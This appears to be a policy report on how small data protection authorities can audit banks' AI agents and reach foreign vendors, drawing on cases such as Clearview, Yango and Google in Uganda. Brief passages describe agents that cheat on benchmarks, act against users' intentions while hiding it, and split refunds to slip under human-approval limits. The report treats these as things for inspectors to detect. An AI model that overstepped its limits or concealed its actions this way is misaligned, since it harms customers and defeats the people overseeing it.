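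Some honest answers will mislead. HubSpot's platform requires approval of an agent's actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. A manager who remembers leaving the default on could truthfully say that the company requires approval. "We keep logs" could mean a full action log or a monthly count of messages. A company without a list of its agents can't report on the ones its head office doesn't know about.

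The authority can correct for much of this by checking a few of the answers. Suppose 400 firms reply and 320 of them, or 80 per cent, say that a person approves every refund their agent makes. The authority picks 50 of the 320 at random and asks each for an export of the agent's settings and last month's approvals. If only 30 can show that approval was really in place, the better estimate is

*0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48*

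So about 48 per cent of the firms have the control, plus or minus about 11 percentage points. This estimate assumes that firms answering "no" are telling the truth, which seems safe, and it doesn't cover firms that didn't reply. An authority that can carry out 46 audits a year, as Kenya's did, could easily manage fifty document checks.

Self-reports are more useful when they are unflattering. If a third of banks admit that nobody reviews their agents' logs, the true share is probably at least that high, and the authority knows which banks to look at first.

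### Free tests for a small authority

Several of these resources cost nothing to read, and an official with no programming skills could use most of them:

| Resource | What an authority could use it for | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Agent Index | Looking up what a vendor had disclosed, and asking about the gaps | Changes since 2025, smaller vendors and the bank's settings |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Comparing model versions on cheating and prompt injection | The bank's tasks, tools and permissions |
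| Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench | Seeing how agents cheat, from full records | Customer service, and any model not yet tested |
| METR's list of agent incidents | Examples for training inspectors and writing questions | How often such incidents happen |

The last of these, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, and scores each for how far the agent overstepped and how much it hid. In 25 cases, the agent did both. An inspector who has read a few of the 44 cases will know to compare an agent's own account of its work with the bank's other records.

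Gray Swan's tracker is probably the best place to start, because it is current, it lists exact model versions, and anyone can reuse its data with credit. Each quarter, the authority could publish a one-page summary in the local language and ask any bank using a model near the bottom to explain its extra safeguards. It shouldn't ban models for low scores, since a low-scoring model that can only read opening hours is safer than a high-scoring one that can move money.

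Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench is free to download, but running it on a new model requires a programmer and fees for using the model. Most small authorities would do better to read the published records and test the bank's own agent. An inspector with a test account could give the agent 59 tasks that each offer a tempting shortcut, such as splitting a refund just above the limit for human approval into two smaller refunds. If the agent takes none of the shortcuts, she can be 95 per cent confident that it would take them in fewer than 5 per cent of similar tasks. The test would take about ten hours at ten minutes a task, and she should repeat it when the bank changes the model.

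## Reaching vendors in other countries

Suppose a bank's AI agent sends a customer's hospital details to a stranger. The bank's action log shows that the message went out, but not why. The platform vendor abroad holds the record of what the model received and returned, and perhaps a copy of the customer's message.

An authority has legal reach over a foreign company if its country's law covers that company. It can still go for years without practical reach, which is the ability to get evidence from the company, make it obey orders and collect fines.

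Extending a law to foreign companies is often easier than enforcing it against them, but the law's reach can be weaker for an agent vendor than for a social network. A social network decides for itself how it uses people's data, while an agent vendor mostly processes data for a customer, such as a bank. Under the GDPR, a processor outside Europe isn't directly covered just because its customer is European, so the customer has to bind it by contract. Other laws are broader, such as Uganda's, which covers anyone abroad who handles Ugandan citizens' data.

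### Going through the bank

The easiest route for the authority is to use the bank's rights against the vendor. GDPR-style laws typically require a processor (the vendor) to give the controller (the bank) the information it needs to prove compliance, and to allow audits. The authority can order the bank to request the vendor's records of the misdirected message and pass them on to the authority. If the vendor refuses, the authority can order the bank to stop using the agent for customer mail, so the vendor risks losing a client.

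This works less well for records that the vendor keeps for its own purposes. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, accepts in its guidance that a cloud provider may be a controller when it secures its own cloud, according to Gibson Dunn's *Europe* (2026). A vendor could therefore argue that the bank has no right to its security logs, which might show whether an attacker caused the leak.

Ireland's figures suggest that authorities find it much easier to collect from local organisations. Data Protection Commission's *Fines*, a list last updated in April 2026, gives the status of 35 entries:

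| Who was fined | Entries | Collected | Amount collected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large technology companies | 13 | 2 | €17.45 million |
| Irish banks, public bodies, charities and other local organisations | 22 | 19 | About €2.6 million |

The comparison exaggerates the advantage of being local, because no local fine exceeded €750,000 and a small fine is seldom worth appealing. The technology companies also have offices in Ireland, where a fine becomes payable only after a court confirms it. An appeal postpones that confirmation, so the delay in payment comes from the legal process rather than distance.

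Authorities have also acted against customers of a foreign company they couldn't reach. In 2021 Sweden's authority fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor for using Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company. It also told them to get the data they had sent to Clearview erased, as far as possible. The police couldn't guarantee erasure because they didn't control Clearview's servers. The Dutch authority has warned organisations that they risk large penalties if they use the service.

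### Requiring a local address

A country can require foreign companies to register or appoint a local representative, which at least gives the authority someone to contact. Uganda's Personal Data Protection Office (PDPO) tried this with Google, although the office has no power to impose fines.

Four Ugandans wrote to Google in October 2024 and got no answer. On 8 November they complained to Uganda's Personal Data Protection Office (PDPO), which had 30 days by law to decide. In February 2025 the PDPO said it was seeking a settlement with Google, and the complainants went to court over the delay, according to Nile Post's *Activists sue Data Protection Office, Google over alleged Data Violations*. The PDPO issued its decision on 18 July, more than eight months after the complaint.

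Google argued that it had no physical presence in Uganda, so it didn't have to register and the rules on transferring personal data abroad didn't apply to it. Uganda's Personal Data Protection Office (PDPO) rejected this argument because Google collects data from users in Uganda and decides how to use that data. It ordered Google to register within 30 days and to document the legal basis and safeguards for its transfers, as Wanyama (2025) explains in *Ugandan Regulator Finds Google in Breach of Country’s Data Protection Law*.

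Wanyama doubted that the orders would have much force, because the PDPO can only declare what the law requires. It also can't award compensation and has to refer complainants to a court. But Today Africa reports that Google withdrew its appeal and agreed to comply. That account relies on a LinkedIn post by Ssekamwa Frank, one of the complainants, who led their legal team. There is no public confirmation that Google has registered or handed over the documents.

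If Google does comply, a regulator that can't impose fines will have obtained something that much richer regulators have failed to get from other companies. But registration is a very small burden for Google, and the PDPO didn't order it to keep data in Uganda, so the case is weak evidence of whether Google would obey an order that hurt its business.

The ruling's most useful point for agents is that a company doesn't need permission before each transfer abroad, but must record the legal basis, safeguards and justification, and let inspectors see them (DLA Piper, *Uganda data protection regulator clarifies compliance requirements for offshore entities*, 2025). An agent may send data abroad several times in one conversation, so approving every transfer would be impractical. A company could instead keep a record for each type of transfer, which an inspector could compare with the agent's action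 log.

A vendor with a local address may still not pay fines or follow orders. World obtained its registration in Kenya while it was defying the ODPC. A vendor's local representative might also be a company with no assets and no access to the vendor's systems. For enterprise agents, the authority could tell banks to buy only from vendors that accept legal papers in the country, which would give vendors that want the contracts a reason to appoint a local representative.

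### Asking the vendor's home authority

Europe has a formal version of this route. Under the GDPR, a company that operates in several European countries deals mainly with the authority in the country where it has its main establishment, called the lead authority. A customer in Finland can complain to the Finnish authority, which passes the case to the lead authority. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) settles the dispute.

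The system lets a small authority benefit from an investigation it could not run itself, but it makes everyone wait for one office. For example, French drivers' complaint against Uber, extended in 2021, went to the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands. The Dutch authority fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 over information it owed drivers, then €290 million in July 2024 over data transfers abroad. A further fine of nearly €825 million concerned automated decisions to cut drivers off from the platform, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions*. An AI agent that freezes bank customers' accounts would raise much the same issue, but the bank could replace the agent several times while an authority worked through a case like this.

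A new EU procedural regulation, adopted in late 2025 and applicable from April 2027, is meant to speed up cases. It generally gives the lead authority 15 months to propose a decision, with up to 12 more for complex cases, and 12 months under a simpler procedure. The deadlines don't give authorities more investigators, though, and companies can still appeal the final decision.

In Dublin in July 2026, the authorities discussed the staffing problem and considered letting the authority that received a complaint lend resources to the lead authority (EDPB, 2026). For example, if a Finnish complaint needed a specialist in AI logs, Finland might send one to Dublin instead of waiting for Ireland to hire. Lending would help most when the complaints come from one country and the company is based in another. The idea was still only a possibility, and authorities that are short of staff themselves may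 have few people to lend.

A regulator in Nairobi is not a member of this system but can still make some use of it. The GDPR covers processing by a company's European establishment wherever the affected people live. If the vendor's Irish subsidiary processes messages for a Kenyan bank, Irish law binds that subsidiary as a processor, and the Kenyan regulator could send its evidence to the DPC. The DPC has thousands of other complaints and no duty to run the case on Kenya's timetable. A precise request, such as one to check whether the vendor kept copies of one category of messages, is more likely to succeed than a request to investigate the agent.

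### Joining a shared investigation

The case of Yango, a taxi app, shows what authorities can achieve together when a company is based in one country and its customers are in others. The Dutch authority, acting as lead, fined Yango's Dutch parent, MLU, €100 million on 1 April 2026 for sending Finnish and Norwegian users' data to Russia without adequate protection, and banned further transfers. Meduza's *Yandex subsidiary fined for transferring Yango taxi users’ personal data to Russia* (2026) describes the decision as a joint one by the three countries' authorities.

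Finland had raised the matter with the Dutch in 2021 and 2022. In August 2023 it tried to stop the transfers from 1 September with an emergency order, but postponed the order at the end of August and revoked it in September, according to National Cyber Security Centre Finland's *How to request the deletion of your personal data* (2023). The Dutch opened a formal investigation on 5 December, and the Finns and Norwegians joined it 13 days later. The investigation took nearly 28 months to reach a fine, whereas the new regulation would have given the Dutch at most 27 months to propose one.

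The investigators examined the technology in detail. PPC Land's *Yango's EUR100M GDPR fine* explains that until November 2023 the company kept encrypted data in Russia on the same servers as the keys. It then moved the keys to Frankfurt but kept sending encrypted data to Russia. The Dutch authority rejected this safeguard because, for much of the period, one man was a director of both the Dutch parent and the Russian company that received the data, and he could plausibly have obtained the means to identify people. An inspector looking at the bank's vendor should likewise ask who can obtain the keys, even if the vendor says the data are encrypted.

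Yango's operating company, Ridetech, told the Dutch authority that it was closing and that the services in Finland and Norway had stopped. The Finnish and Norwegian authorities found that providers using the Yango brand were still registered and offering rides, which the Dutch could not easily have seen themselves. MLU took over Ridetech's obligations, so closing the company did not end its liability. The Dutch authority considered the whole group's €12.08 billion revenue when setting the fine.

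MLU said it would challenge the fine, and there is no public evidence that it has paid. The inquiry may still have changed MLU's conduct. The company moved the keys a few days before the formal investigation began and routed all data through European servers in July 2025. The Dutch authority considered these changes insufficient.

Canada's investigation of OpenAI produced changes without a fine. The federal privacy commissioner and the authorities of Québec, British Columbia and Alberta examined how the company trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The federal inquiry began in April 2023, and the joint findings came out on 6 May 2026, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *AI Innovation Meets Privacy Regulation*.

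The four authorities agreed that OpenAI had collected too much personal information and lacked valid consent for training. They disagreed about whether it had fixed the problem. The federal commissioner considered the complaint conditionally resolved because of OpenAI's new measures. British Columbia and Alberta left it unresolved because, under their laws, OpenAI still lacked proper consent for models based on scraped data. Québec reached different conclusions on different issues. Authorities can therefore share evidence even when their laws and conclusions differ.

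OpenAI now filters names, phone numbers and other personal details from public and licensed training data, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*. OpenAI also promised to make several further changes within three or six months and to report quarterly until all of them were complete. The last deadlines fell in November 2026, so publishing the reports would show whether OpenAI met its deadlines.

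The filter may help people outside Canada, because a provider is unlikely to train a separate model for each country. But the authorities took three years to publish their findings, and by then OpenAI had retired the models they had investigated. A small authority joining a similar inquiry should ask for early commitments on current models and leave the final report for later.

### Taking an order to court abroad

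Almost every route failed against Clearview. The French, Greek, Italian and Dutch authorities fined it roughly €100 million in total for scraping people's photos into its database. It had paid nothing by April 2025, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025). The privacy group noyb, whose complaint is covered in The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025), said the fines were still unpaid in October 2025. There seems to be no later report of a payment, so the four authorities have probably collected nothing.

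The lead-authority system did not apply because Clearview has no European establishment. Every European authority could act against it, but only for people in its own country, according to heise online's *Clearview*. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million and issued four orders with penalties for noncompliance. It also complained that Clearview had never appointed the European representative the GDPR requires, according to the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*. The requirement therefore failed to give regulators a local address for the company.

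Greece fined Clearview €20 million but had trouble even delivering the decision. Its foreign ministry sent the papers to the consulate in New York, where Clearview lists its legal address, and nobody picked them up. Italy got no response either, and its state lawyers suggested hiring an American law firm. Greece's tax authority couldn't collect the fine because Clearview had no business in Greece and because no agreement with the United States covered such fines.

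Courts often refuse to enforce another country's public penalties unless a treaty requires it. Solomon reports that a 2021 study for the EDPB warned of this problem. Biometric Update reports in *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* that Guido Scorza, of the Italian authority, still hoped an American judge might order Clearview to comply once the FTC had formally notified the company. Such an order would set a valuable precedent, but the chance of getting one is a weak basis for a small authority's budget.

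Britain has not settled how far its data protection law applies to foreign companies. The ICO fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. A tribunal held in 2023 that the ICO had no jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal largely reversed that decision in October 2025. Clearview then got permission to appeal (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025).

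The appeal court heard the case in October 2026. It had to consider whether Clearview monitors people's behaviour, whether its work relates to monitoring by its clients, and whether serving foreign governments takes that work outside British law (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview also argues that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). No judgment seems to be public yet.

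The Dutch authority is investigating whether Clearview's directors are personally liable. In Austria, noyb filed a criminal complaint that could send executives to prison, particularly if they travel to Europe. Either threat could influence executives who ignore fines, but a small authority would need a cooperative prosecutor and a very serious case.

A civil claim may be easier to enforce abroad than a fine, because foreign courts are generally more willing to enforce private debts than public penalties. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention, under which courts enforce arbitration awards from abroad. If the vendor's contract requires it to supply logs and compensate the bank for leaks, the bank could take a dispute to arbitration. The authority can't bring the claim itself, and the vendor's standard terms may limit what the bank can recover to a year's fees or less.

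### Why the results differ

| Case | Evidence | Obedience | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google in Uganda | Ordered to supply transfer records; delivery unconfirmed | Reportedly agreed to comply | The PDPO cannot fine |
| OpenAI in Canada | Enough for detailed findings on training data | Some changes made, others promised | No fine |
| Yango in Europe | Detailed findings on servers, keys and ownership | Partial changes during the inquiry; ban imposed in 2026 | €100 million fine, which MLU said it would challenge |
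| Clearview in the EU | Hardly any response from the company | Apparently none | Nothing by October 2025 |

Google, OpenAI and Yango all had users they wanted to keep, and Yango had a company in the Netherlands. Clearview said it had no European customers, and it sells mainly to American agencies. That difference probably matters more than the size of the fine or the wording of the law. Four famous cases can't prove this, but companies in the World and Meta cases also tended to obey when an authority could delay something they wanted.

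An agent vendor is usually more like Google than Clearview, because it has paying customers in the country. Its willingness to cooperate may depend on how many it has, since a vendor with only one bank as a customer there could leave, as Meta threatened to do in Nigeria, without losing much revenue.

### Networks a small authority can join

No worldwide body can order a vendor to obey. Several networks help authorities find each other, share information and sometimes investigate together:

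| Network | Who it is for | What it offers | Enforcement so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global Privacy Assembly | Independent authorities worldwide | Meetings, joint statements and a voluntary arrangement for sharing evidence | British and Australian investigation of Clearview |
| Global CAPE | Privacy enforcement authorities, including some outside the Asia-Pacific region | A standard way to request help and share confidential information | Its Asia-Pacific predecessor supported the Ashley Madison case |
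| Network of African Data Protection Authorities | African authorities | Training, contacts and common positions | No known joint sanction of a vendor |
| Ibero-American Data Protection Network | Authorities in Latin America, Spain and Portugal | Common guidance and coordinated inquiries | Coordinated action on ChatGPT from 2023, but no known joint sanction |

The Global Privacy Assembly is the obvious place to start, and Kenya's ODPC already takes part in its awards. Britain and Australia began a joint investigation of Clearview in 2020 under the Assembly's cooperation arrangement. Australia ordered the company to stop collecting Australians' images in 2021, and Britain fined it in 2022. The network couldn't make Clearview obey these decisions, and in 2024 Australia's commissioner decided that further action against the company wasn't warranted.

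Global CAPE (the Global Cooperation Arrangement for Privacy Enforcement) grew out of an arrangement among Asia-Pacific economies. Under that earlier arrangement, Australia and Canada jointly investigated the 2015 breach at Ashley Madison, a Canadian-owned dating site for people seeking affairs. The company made binding commitments as a result, and the FTC, which had worked with both countries, reached a settlement with it that included a payment. The case is a better precedent for an agent vendor than Clearview because the company's home authority, which could act against it directly, took part from the start.

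Neither arrangement obliges an authority to help. The Council of Europe's Convention 108, a data protection treaty open to countries outside Europe, does require its members to assist each other. Mauritius, Senegal, Argentina and Ireland have joined, but the United States, where most leading model providers are based, has not.

The known successes came mainly from rich authorities with staff to spare, so membership alone probably won't get a small authority the vendor's logs, but it could save months of work. Before opening a case about the misdirected message, the authority could ask other members whether they have investigated the vendor and which records they obtained. Members may be unable to share confidential files, but even the name of the right log would help the bank ask for it.

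### Whether the bank should answer for everything

Since all the routes abroad are slow, an authority might hold the deployer, such as a bank, fully responsible for whatever its agent does, including faults that began with the vendor. The bank is within the authority's reach, and if it has to pay for the vendor's mistakes, it has a reason to choose a careful vendor and to insist on a contract that requires the vendor to compensate it.

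Making the bank liable doesn't give it control over the vendor's software. In the Yango case, Ridetech was the company that answered to European regulators, but only the Russian company could modify the app's software. Ridetech was hardly an innocent customer, since it belonged to the same corporate group, but an independent bank would have even less influence over a vendor's code.

The bank may also be too small to pay for a fix. Suppose the vendor could prevent a certain kind of leak by spending $500,000, and each bank that uses the agent expects to lose $30,000 from such leaks. No single bank would pay for the change, although it would be worthwhile for 17 of them together:

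*17 × $30,000 = $510,000*

Holding each of the 17 banks liable would then worry the banks but not get the vendor to fix the problem, unless they negotiated together or the vendor expected to lose their business. A banking association could request the fix on behalf of them all. Clinics and shops would find that harder, since they rarely buy software as a group.

Full liability could also discourage a bank from reporting a vendor's hidden faults, or lead it to keep fewer records, in the belief that the authority can't punish it for faults the authority doesn't know about.

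A fairer version would separate the customer's compensation from the fine. The bank would owe compensation for unlawful harm even if the vendor caused it, and could try to recover the money from the vendor under their contract. The fine would depend on what the bank could have controlled: whether it limited the agent's access to hospital details, checked the vendor's terms and acted on warnings. A careful bank would have some protection, and the customer would not have to pursue a company abroad. In Kenya, the compensation rule would need a firmer legal basis because of the court's doubts about the commissioner's power to award damages.

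The bank could prevent some evidence problems by requiring the platform to copy each request to the model, and each reply, to storage that the bank controls. When the hospital details reached the stranger, the investigator could see what the agent had sent to the model and what instruction came back, without asking the vendor. The bank would have to protect these copies and delete them on schedule.

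The authority could reasonably hold a bank responsible for failing to obtain such records, especially if other vendors offered them, but not for failing to know whether the vendor secretly kept another copy or trained a model on it. Punishing the bank also wouldn't make the vendor delete anything. To get data deleted, the authority still needs the vendor's cooperation or the help of another authority that can inspect the vendor's servers.
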